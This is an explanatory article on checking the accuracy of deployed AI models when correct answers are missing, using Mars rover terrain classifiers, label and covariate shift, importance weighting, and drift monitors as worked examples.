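# Validating deployed AI models without ground truth in disconnected and autonomous systems

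## Why is the correct answer missing when it is needed?

Engineers usually validate an AI model by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and counting how often the model gets them right. The correct answer is the *ground truth*, and the recorded correct answer for one input is that input's *label*. Once the model is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, so engineers can keep measuring its accuracy only if somebody finds the correct answers another way. For spacecraft, vehicles out of radio contact, and computers in air-gapped facilities (sites with no outside network connection), often nobody can do this in time, so operators have to rely on indirect signs that the model is still working.

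The Mars rover Perseverance mostly drives without waiting for instructions from Earth, because they would take too long to arrive. According to NASA's *Space Communications*, a radio signal takes about four minutes to travel between Earth and Mars when the planets are closest and about 24 when they are farthest apart, and a reply takes just as long. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself. At the longest distance, it would cover another 74 metres between sending a picture of the ground ahead and receiving an order to stop, even if somebody on Earth answered at once. The rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, including 403 of the 411 metres it covered on 19 June 2025.

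Such a rover could use a model that classifies the ground ahead in each camera image as safe or unsafe. Perseverance's own planner builds a height map from stereo images and steers around slopes and rocks, but the map does not reveal flat sand in which the wheels will spin. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a camera model to fill that gap, using 45 km of Perseverance's driving data. They tried it on a test rover on Earth, but mostly on flat ground with large rocks, so the trial did not test how it handles slippery sand. If a model like this marks a patch of sand as safe, the rover drives onto it, and the correct answer becomes known only afterwards, if at all.

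There is too little time to check the model's output, but this problem eases when the model runs on Earth. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that a generative AI model had planned on the ground. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. They were checking that the commands were compatible with the flight software, and a simulation cannot measure the grip of a particular slope on Mars.

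### Late, partial, costly or absent answers

A bank decides on a card payment in moments but learns whether it was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the cardholder complains. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this gap the *blind period*. Quality checks on new software lengthen it, and a financial institution can take six months or more to go from suspecting a problem to confirming it. The rover's blind period is much shorter, but it still lasts too long because it ends only when the wheels reach the sand.

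A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it has correct answers for only some applicants. Researchers call such data *selective labels*. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model gives each applicant a score and the outcome becomes visible only if the score reaches a threshold, so the model's own decisions determine which cases can be used to test it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented their accuracy on everyone who applied. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same long-standing problem in medicine, where it is called verification bias. Doctors establish the disease for certain only in patients they send for the definitive test, and those patients are not a random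 sample.

The terrain model has selective labels too. Chiu and colleagues score theirs largely against *slip*, the fraction of the commanded movement that did not happen. If the wheels turn through 10 metres and the cameras register 7 metres of progress, slip is 0.3. The rover can measure slip only where it has driven. Driving over a patch that the model wrongly classified as safe reveals the error, but the rover goes around patches classified as unsafe, so errors there go undetected. High slip is also rare in the data, presumably because the human planners and the onboard software were already avoiding ground that looked bad.

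Sometimes people could produce the correct answers, but doing so would take too much work. Durai and Doran (2026), in *MANTLE*, describe AI4MARS, a collection of rover images with terrain labels. It has about 326,000 labels on 35,000 images, with ten annotators per image, plus some 1,500 labels from rover planners and scientists for validation. The crowd's outlines were still too coarse for small, irregular boulders. Labels for terrain type also don't show whether a six-wheeled rover will have enough grip. Chiu and colleagues say it is impractical to label terrain by hand according to how well a rover can cross it.

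A shortage of labels is a bigger problem when the model is rarely wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) lists strict labelling budgets and extremely low error rates among the constraints on monitoring. If a model errs once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 500 labelled cases will contain no errors about 61% of the time.

Some correct answers can never be obtained, regardless of time or money. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), doctors limited life support or another fatal event occurred before anyone could see whether the patient would have recovered. Experts gave three to five estimates per patient of what would have happened,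 but the researchers do not treat these as ground truth. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could still predict substantially different chances of recovery for the unknown ones, and the known outcomes cannot show which model is right.

A spacecraft can create the same gap by design. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, outlines a mission to Neptune and its moon Triton on which an onboard detector checks plasma readings for moments when magnetic field lines reconnect. The spacecraft saves the data only when the detector finds such an event. Scientists could later identify a false detection from the saved data, but they could not identify a missed event because its data would have been discarded.

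These situations leave an operator with different options. The operator can still make a correction after a late answer, and can buy an expensive one where it matters most. Being out of contact removes much of that advantage. On Earth, a geologist's opinion of an image is expensive but available, while a rover that has to move within a minute cannot get that opinion in time.

### What operators measure instead

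In place of labels, operators use *proxy signals*, which they can measure without knowing the correct answer and treat as a sign of the model's accuracy. For the terrain model, one would be the share of ground that it marks unsafe each day. If the share jumped from 10% to 40%, operators could not tell from that number alone whether the rover had reached worse ground or the model had become less accurate. A *monitor* is software that tracks a deployed model, often through such signals, and raises an alarm or rejects an output.

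The model's stated confidence is another candidate. Its usefulness depends on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a terrain model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the patches it rates 90% likely to be safe are safe. Checking this requires labels, so calibration can only be measured on past data, and somebody has to assume that it still holds for new data. Shen and colleagues stress that near a threshold for action, a small error in the stated probability can change the decision. For their patients with unknowable outcomes, the ordinary check of calibration has no meaning.

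Some operators generate their own labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a hospital system in which a language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report and compares it with an image model's prediction. This is closer to ground truth than a confidence score, but the extraction can be wrong, so a mismatch may be either model's error. According to the review, a clinical system's advice can also change what happens to the patient, in which case the outcome no longer reliably shows whether the prediction was correct.

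### Three kinds of drift

A model can be accurate when it is deployed and lose accuracy later. *Drift*, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. In the definitions that follow, x is the input (here the image) and y is the right answer (safe or unsafe). P(x) is the mix of images, P(y) is how common safe and unsafe ground are, and P(y given x) is how likely ground with a given appearance is to be unsafe. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define three kinds of drift in these terms in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The last column of the table gives Solozobov's judgement of whether each kind is detectable without labels.

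| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Terrain model | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Winter light lengthens the shadows; the ground is as firm as it was | Yes |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Unsafe patches become twice as common but look as they always did | Partly |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Ground that looks the same gives less grip | No |

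In autumn 2024, Perseverance met something very like concept shift on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. According to Maimone and colleagues, the route planners expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and its surface looked much like loose ground that Perseverance and the older rover Curiosity had crossed before. The surface turned out to be far less cohesive than that earlier ground. Many drives ended in faults, even with raised slip limits, until the planners found a way up along the northern side, where rocks poked through. The planners made this misjudgement themselves, but a camera model trained on the earlier ground would have relied on the same appearance.

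Concept shift stays hidden because if the mix of images is the same as before, so is the mix of the model's outputs, and so is every statistic that a monitor computes from the two. Criminals who commit fraud create this situation deliberately by changing their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones. Whether a change counts as concept shift, however, depends on which inputs the model receives. An instrument that could sense how loose the soil was might have made Summerland Trail a case of an ordinary change of inputs.

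### Damage, and use outside the stated conditions

A model can also become less reliable when its environment stays the same but the machine changes. A force sensor on Perseverance's arm began to drift around October 2022, and engineers recalibrated it the following August. Maimone and colleagues also report at least 46 unreliable memory cells in the processor that the rover uses to locate itself on a map. A faulty camera would alter a terrain model's inputs, which a monitor might detect, but a memory fault could alter the model itself while the images remained normal.

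The system may also be working in conditions where nobody tested it. The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. When Perseverance landed, its software could drive autonomously only on tilts of up to 16 degrees, a limit engineers took from the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand dunes. That limit allowed nearly all driving on the crater floor. But for two months in spring 2024, steeper and rockier terrain ruled out autonomous driving, and the team used simulation studies to justify a higher limit. Distance was also a stated condition. The designers planned for 20 km and tested the motors to 40 km. By December 2025 the rover had driven more than 42 km, and engineers had to test the motors again, to 150 km, to support a new limit of 100 km. A system may still work beyond its limits, but the earlier tests are no longer evidence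 that it will.

### One output and the average

A model's reliability can mean its average accuracy over a period, which an operator wants to know when deciding whether to keep the model in service. It can also mean whether a single prediction is correct, such as one about the patch of sand a rover is about to drive onto.

A system's average success rate can be very different from its success rate in a particular place. Perseverance tracks its movement by *visual odometry*, which follows features of the ground from one image to the next and has succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. But it failed 34 times on one 75-metre stretch of visually bland ground, which the rover crossed in three drives in late 2024. Those were 42% of all the mission's failures, which implies about 80 failures in roughly 48,000 attempts. The average was correct, but it couldn't predict whether odometry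 would work over the next metre. Dolin and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where a good average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

In those failures, the software reported that it could not match the images. A terrain classifier gives no such warning, because it returns "safe" in the same form whether it is right or wrong. It is also hard to score. Slip is the difference between the wheels' motion and the motion measured by visual odometry, so where visual odometry fails, slip cannot be measured and there are no labels to check the classifier against.

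Chiu and colleagues report both kinds of result. On 35 days of driving held back from training, their model detected about 70% of the unsafe ground, and about 84% of its warnings were right. Those figures are averages, but the model also predicts a range of possible slip for each point in an image and treats a wide range as a hazard in itself. This is an attempt to judge individual outputs, and it is only as reliable as the predicted range.

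### What practitioners told NIST

These difficulties also arise outside space. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the report in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report total participation of over 250, but the attendances they list add up to 216.

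The report lists three barriers to determining whether a system continues to work as intended: the difficulty of detecting performance degradation and drift, the lack of high-quality ground truth datasets, and the overhead of tracking a system over long periods. One workshop participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. The report records what experts find hard, particularly about generative AI, but does not measure how often ground truth is missing or how much harm follows. It supports the ground-truth barrier with workshop remarks and a couple of papers, including one by Dolin and colleagues, who write that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A separate literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also found label scarcity to be a distinct theme in the research, because accuracy cannot be computed without labelled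 data.

Another participant asked, "How to conduct monitoring in an air-gapped, secure environment?" Rao and colleagues list the question under the risk that monitoring may infringe security and privacy, separately from the barriers about ground truth and drift, and record no answer. In a sealed facility, security restrictions also limit the ground truth available. If the logs may not leave, no outside expert can label them, so any ground truth has to come from the people and records already inside.

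## Can accuracy be known without labels?

An operator who gets no labels after deployment still has the labelled data from before deployment and the new inputs the system records. Whether these are enough to determine the model's accuracy depends on what the operator is willing to assume about the drift between the two datasets.

Suppose a terrain model is used on two types of ground, bedrock and sand. In tests it was right on 98% of bedrock patches and 80% of sand patches. The test patches were 80% bedrock and 20% sand, so its overall accuracy was 94.4%. After deployment the mix reverses to 20% bedrock and 80% sand. If the model is still as accurate on each type, its overall accuracy is now 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 80% = 83.6%. But the sand may also have become looser without looking any different, which would change the right answer for some patches. If the model is now right on only half of the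 sand patches, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 50% = 59.6%.

The loosening of the sand is a concept shift, so the images and the model's outputs are the same in both cases. A million more images would give a more exact estimate of the 20/80 mix, but they wouldn't show which case is true.

### The impossibility result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. In its setting, the operator knows P_old(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and right answers before deployment, and P_new(x), the distribution of inputs after it, but not P_new(y given x), the new relation between inputs and right answers. A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of the available kinds of data would determine its value. The paper shows that accuracy on the new data is identifiable if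 and only if P_old(x, y), P_new(x) and the operator's assumptions about the shift allow only one possible P_new(y given x).

Half of the proof is simple. If only one relation is possible, the operator knows how likely each answer is to be right for each input, and can calculate the model's accuracy from that.

For the other half, suppose that two relations, P and P′, both fit everything the operator knows, and that they differ on some inputs that actually occur. Garg and colleagues construct a model whose accuracy depends on which of the two is true. Wherever P makes "unsafe" more likely than P′ does, this model answers "safe", and wherever P makes it less likely, the model answers "unsafe". Its error rate under P is then higher than under P′ by

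∫ |P(unsafe given x) − P′(unsafe given x)| P_new(x) dx,

which is greater than zero. The same data therefore fit two different accuracies.

The proof applies to methods that must work for any model. For a particular model, the two relations might give the same accuracy because losses on some inputs cancel gains on others, but the operator would need some reason to believe this. The result also means that finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible model, since anyone who knew P_new(y given x) could determine the best answer to every input. Garg and colleagues offer a practical estimator based on the model's confidence, average thresholded confidence, and say that it must also fail on some shifts.

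### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Covariate shift is one assumption that leaves a single possible relation, because it says that P(y given x) has not changed. The operator can then reuse the old labels, counting each old case more or less heavily according to how common its kind has become. This is *importance weighting*. The weight of an input is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and the estimated error rate is the average over the old labelled cases of w(x) × (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right).

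In the terrain example, 1,000 old cases include 800 of type A with 16 errors and 200 of type B with 40 errors. Type A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and type B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted errors total 16 × 0.25 + 40 × 4 = 164 per 1,000, which gives the same 83.6% accuracy as before. Real images don't come sorted into two types, so practitioners have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish old and new inputs.

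The estimate becomes sensitive to single errors where old data are scarce. If the tests had included only 10 sand patches in 1,000, each would carry a weight of 80, and one more error among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 8 points. Where there are no old data, P_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) lists overlap between old and new inputs as an additional assumption of reweighting. If a tenth of the new inputs are of an untested kind, the model's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall figure is uncertain by 10 points even if covariate shift holds for the rest.

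The method can also handle selective labels like the rover's. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives the error rate on new data when the old labels cover only selected cases. The derivation needs four assumptions, and the paper notes that observable data cannot directly test some of them, including covariate shift, which assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. New inputs can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but any mix that the old data cover is compatible with an unchanged relation.

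Researchers can test the covariate shift assumption when they have labels from both settings. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) did this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, for a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted the result at one site from the data of another, adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income and politics. The prediction intervals missed the actual result more often than they should have, even though the laboratories were trying to follow the same protocol. The assumption failed often enough to matter even in conditions much more controlled than a rover's surroundings.

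### Inverting the confusion matrix under label shift

Label shift calls for a different calculation. Suppose a detector searches a rover's images for dust devils, which are small whirlwinds. In tests it flagged 90% of the images that contained one and 10% of the images that didn't. It now flags 34% of all images. If dust devils and empty landscapes still look as they did, those two rates still hold, and the share of images with a dust devil, π, must satisfy

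0.34 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π),

so π is 30%.

The model's *confusion matrix* is the table of such rates, with one entry for each pair of true class and model answer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) applies the same calculation to any number of classes by inverting the matrix. Once the class frequencies are known, the error rate can be calculated. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the error rate within each group of cases as π × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate), where π is the proportion of positive cases in the group. For the dust devil detector this is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 10%, so its accuracy is 90%.

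Accuracy also has a lower bound under label shift. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that accuracy is lowest when a batch consists entirely of the class the model recognises least well. Chiu and colleagues' terrain model caught about 70% of unsafe ground, so its lower bound would be at most about 70%.

Lipton and colleagues' method requires two conditions besides label shift itself. Every class that occurs now must have occurred in the old data, and the matrix must be invertible, which means that the model must be able to distinguish the classes. A detector that flags half of the images with dust devils and half of those without will flag half of any batch, so its output gives no information about π. If the rates are 55% and 45%, π can be estimated, but a one-point error in the measured share of flagged images moves the estimate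 by ten points, compared with 1.25 points for the 90/10 detector.

Errors in the matrix cause the same problem. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the matrix can amplify even slight errors. Such errors are likely when some classes are rare. In *Mars Image Content Classification*, Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe classifiers that sort NASA's Mars images on the ground so that people can search them. Only 15 of their 2,900 labelled images from the Curiosity rover show wheel tracks. If wheel tracks became common, the estimate of how well the model recognises them would depend on a handful of images.

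Lipton et al. and Zhang et al. both tested their methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created the shift by changing how often each class appeared, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The experiments are good evidence that the calculation works under that assumption, but they don't show how often it holds in deployment.

Unlabelled data can provide evidence against label shift, but not against covariate shift. If only the share of dust devils has changed, the 90/10 detector must still flag between 10% and 90% of images, so if it flags 3% of a large batch, something else has changed. Lipton and colleagues describe a fuller test, which reweights the old images by the estimated class frequencies and compares them with the new ones. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match does not rule out other explanations. *A review of domain adaptation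 without target labels* (2019) concludes that neither covariate shift nor label shift can be verified without labels from the new conditions.

### One set of data, two accuracies

The operator's choice of assumption matters because, as Garg and colleagues show, no method of estimating accuracy can be right under both covariate shift and label shift. The dust devil detector can illustrate why. Suppose that 10% of the old images contained a dust devil. Of 1,000 old images, the detector flagged 180, 90 of them correctly, and left 820 unflagged, 810 of them correctly. For simplicity, suppose also that the flag is all anyone knows about an image. The detector now flags 34% of new images.

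| | If covariate shift holds | If label shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| What has stayed the same | Half of flagged images contain a dust devil | The detector flags 90% of images with dust devils and 10% of the rest |
| Images with dust devils now | 17.8% | 30% |
| Accuracy now | 82.2% | 90% |

Other assumptions allow inputs and classes to shift together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) defines one, *sparse joint shift*, in which the change involves the labels and only a few input features. This covers more situations, but the operator still has to assume that the rest has stayed the same.

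### Why more unlabelled data does not help

Some systems return several possible answers when a single answer would be too uncertain. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether unlabelled data can determine how cautious such a system should be. The system must include the right answer for, say, 90% of the cases in every class, without listing so many answers that it becomes useless.

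The proof compares two possible worlds with exactly the same inputs. Suppose 20% of the new images show smooth ground that the model rates as clearly safe, and another 5% show unsafe ground that it recognises. In the first world, the smooth ground is safe. In the second, it is all unsafe, so 25% of the images show unsafe ground. To cover 90% of those, the system must include "unsafe" in its output for 22.5% of all images. The ground it recognises as unsafe accounts for at most 5%, so the other 17.5% or more must come from smooth images it would otherwise have passed as safe. That means warning about at least seven in eight of the smooth images. The system gives the same warnings in the first world because its inputs are the same, but there the smooth ground is safe and the warnings about it are needless. More images would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

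*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows that a method that guarantees 90% coverage under any shift must, in the worst case, return on average at least 90% of the possible labels. For a classifier with 19 classes, such as the one trained on Curiosity's images, that means about 17 labels per picture.

These are worst cases, and Han and colleagues say that guarantees without labels remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links old and new conditions. In their experiments, real shifts had very different effects. They set thresholds for a model that recognises human actions so that its set of predicted answers would include the right one 90% of the time. From new camera angles, the set included the right answer 93% of the time, and 88% of the time for the weakest class. On a different dataset with different sensors, this fell to 49% overall and almost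 zero for the weakest class. An operator could not have predicted from the old thresholds which result to expect, but could have done so from a labelled sample of the new conditions.

### Changed surroundings or faulty data

The discussion so far has assumed that new inputs accurately record new conditions, but inputs can also change because a sensor is faulty. If a rover's images show fewer rocks than before, the ground may be smoother, or the lens may be blurred. Importance weighting would treat blurred rocky ground as smooth ground and estimate the model's accuracy as if its task were easier than it is.

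Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026). Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault has replaced their activity with zeros, which doesn't make them more likely to cancel. They simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. They compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, assuming that only the recording has changed.

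| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but when that assumption was false, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

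Leest and colleagues log what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether a database lookup failed or how old a stored value is. They reproduce each logged fault on the old labelled data, reweight those data for the change in customers using only features the faults have not affected, and run the model on the result. Across twelve datasets with missing-data faults, the average error in the F1 estimate was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the better F1 estimate.

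The faults in these experiments were artificial, and in the main experiments the method had full information about which faults had occurred. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall also occurred without the artificial faults and coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate, but Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Logs can show that the data pipeline has changed, but a change in customer behavior may not appear in them.

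### Justifying an assumption from physics or design

Unlabelled data can't establish the assumption, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of how the inputs and answers arise. One guide is the direction of cause and effect, which *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf and colleagues, 2012) connected to the kinds of shift. Label shift is plausible when the answer causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms or a dust devil produces a streak in an image. Covariate shift is plausible when the input causes the answer. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a cough. In an epidemic, a coughing patient becomes more likely to have pneumonia, so the covariate shift assumption fails, but the disease may still produce the same symptoms, as label shift assumes.

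The terrain model fits neither pattern, because the ground's appearance and wheel slip don't cause each other. Both depend on soil properties the camera can't measure, such as how well the grains hold together. Lipton and colleagues note that when a hidden variable affects both input and answer, neither assumption is strictly true, though label shift may still be a good approximation.

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* describes physical mechanisms as the stable part of a changing world, and the physics of wheel slip is the same on every slope. The relation between an image and slip can still change, because slip depends on the soil's strength, the slope and the load, and pixels are only an indirect measure of some of these. Schölkopf and colleagues note that, in general, a mechanism can stay the same while the unobserved factors that feed into it differ between datasets. Designers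 can strengthen the case for covariate shift by giving the model more of the causes as inputs, such as the slope or a reading of how loose the soil is.

Designers can also define labels so that the right answer for a given input does not change over time. The NASA classifier for images from Mars orbit labels a picture "crater" if the crater is at least a fifth as wide as the image and at least half of its rim is visible. Anyone can check this from the picture alone, so the right label is the same in any season, and the covariate shift assumption holds almost by definition. The label shift assumption is harder to defend for this classifier, because it counts a dune as "bright" until all its frost has gone, and the typical look of a bright dune presumably changes as the frost retreats.

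Processing can correct for some changes in the instrument. The Curiosity images in Wagstaff and colleagues' dataset had already undergone brightness calibration, colour correction and geometric correction, though lighting and resolution still varied a lot. The team trained on images from the first 948 Martian days of the mission and tested on images from days 1,921 to 2,224. A good result on the later images is evidence that the relation held despite the changes in between, but the test can't cover terrain the rover has yet to reach.

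Physics can often support only a limit on how much has changed. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which studies language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, sets a maximum size for the hidden change, then calculates the best and worst results within that limit and how large the change would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In the terrain example, if accuracy on each type of ground has changed by at most 10 points, overall accuracy is between 73.6% and 92%. If the mission needs 70%, the model is good enough as long as accuracy has not fallen by more than 13.6 points on either type.

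*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* takes the limit from Jin and colleagues, who found that the hidden part of a shift was often smaller than the visible part after they standardised both. They restrict that finding to settings like their replication projects, where sites differ for many small, accidental reasons, and exclude cases such as a change in how a study recruits participants. A rover that drives out of a crater onto different rock looks more like the excluded cases. Its operators would do better to set the limit from tests on the worst soil they expect, as engineers did for Perseverance's original tilt limit.

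## What does a change in the inputs show?

An operator with no labels can still check whether new inputs resemble earlier ones. The check needs only the inputs and a stored record of earlier ones, so software can run it aboard a rover or inside a sealed facility. It cannot detect concept shift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs do not. When the inputs change, the operator must still determine whether the change affects the model's performance.

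### How an input monitor works

A camera image holds millions of pixel values, so engineers reduce each image to a few *features*, such as its average brightness or how many edges it contains. They can also use the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes the image. They store a *reference*, a set of feature values from a period when they had reason to think the model worked. Once the model is in use, a monitor compares the features of recent inputs with the reference and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

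One common comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every level of brightness, the monitor calculates the share of images that are darker, once for the reference images and once for the recent ones. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of the reference images and 55% of the recent images are darker than some level, and the gap is no larger at any other level, the statistic is 0.25. The KS test handles one feature at a time, while *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) handles many together. MMD transforms the features so that their averages also reflect their spread and how they vary together, then measures the distance between the averages of the two groups.

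Some difference will appear by chance even if nothing has changed, so engineers need to know how large a chance difference can be. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between 200 reference chest X-rays and 200 new ones. They then pooled all 400, split them at random into two groups of 200, and measured the distance between those groups. They did this 999 times. The *p-value* is the share of all 1,000 splits, including the original split into reference and new X-rays, with a distance at least as large as the original split's. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less has a 5% chance of raising one when nothing has changed.

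A test also needs enough inputs to detect a change. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI after approval, ran KS tests on 34 features of patient records to try to distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. At the lower of its two thresholds, the monitor raised no false alarms on new batches from the first hospital, but it flagged every batch from the second only when batches held at least 500 patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, increased the proportion of men in one of two sets of chest X-rays. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05, but only after a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and a spacecraft that takes few images has the same problem.

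### Three targets for a monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by what they try to detect. A *domain monitor* checks whether the system has left its operational design domain (ODD), usually by applying fixed rules, such as a rover's tilt limit, to readings from other sensors. An *input monitor* looks for *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. A *scope monitor* looks for inputs that this particular model will get wrong, by examining the model's internal values or outputs.

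These targets overlap only partly. A rover can be within its tilt limit and still photograph a kind of rock that was absent from the training images. The model may classify that rock correctly anyway, and it may misclassify a patch of sand that looks like thousands it was trained on. Only the scope monitor's target is defined by accuracy, and without the right answers nobody can be certain which inputs belong to it.

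### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A public dataset provided 12,212 synthetic training images, and they kept the 7,868 (64%) that showed the runway from a position and angle within the stated conditions. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways, with one runway in each image.

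The domain monitor read the aircraft's position and attitude and rejected an image if, for instance, the aircraft was more than three nautical miles out or had rolled by more than ten degrees. The stated conditions also required clear daylight without fog, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset did not record the weather.

The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these values was extremely high or low compared with the training images.

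The scope monitor checked the values in the detector's last layer before its output. Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejected any new detection whose values fell outside every group's range.

They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one where there was none. The predicted outline also had to match closely: the area it shared with the true outline had to be at least 70% of the area that the two covered together. They then calculated three measures, each as a share of all test images:

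- *Safety gain*: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- *Residual hazard*: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost*: the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, 20.2%. The last column is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted, calculated from the other three columns.

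| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they also rejected about 39% of the images the model got right, which is 31.1% of the test set.

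Much of the safety gain came from rejecting so many images. The three monitors rejected 40.8% of the test set, for a safety gain of 9.7%. Rejecting the same number at random would have given about 8.2%. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. The scope monitor was the best at picking out the model's errors, since the model was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected. For the input monitor the figure was 21%, barely above the 20.2% for the whole test set, so in this test set the unusualness of an image was almost no help in predicting whether the model would be wrong.

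This count slightly understates the domain monitor's performance, because nobody had promised that the system would work outside the stated conditions, and an operator might want to reject those images even if the model handles them well. Dario and colleagues still conclude that monitors like these make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

They also distorted the test images with five effects at three strengths each. The table shows the input monitor's results on some of these distortions.

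| Distortion | Model's error rate | Images rejected | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

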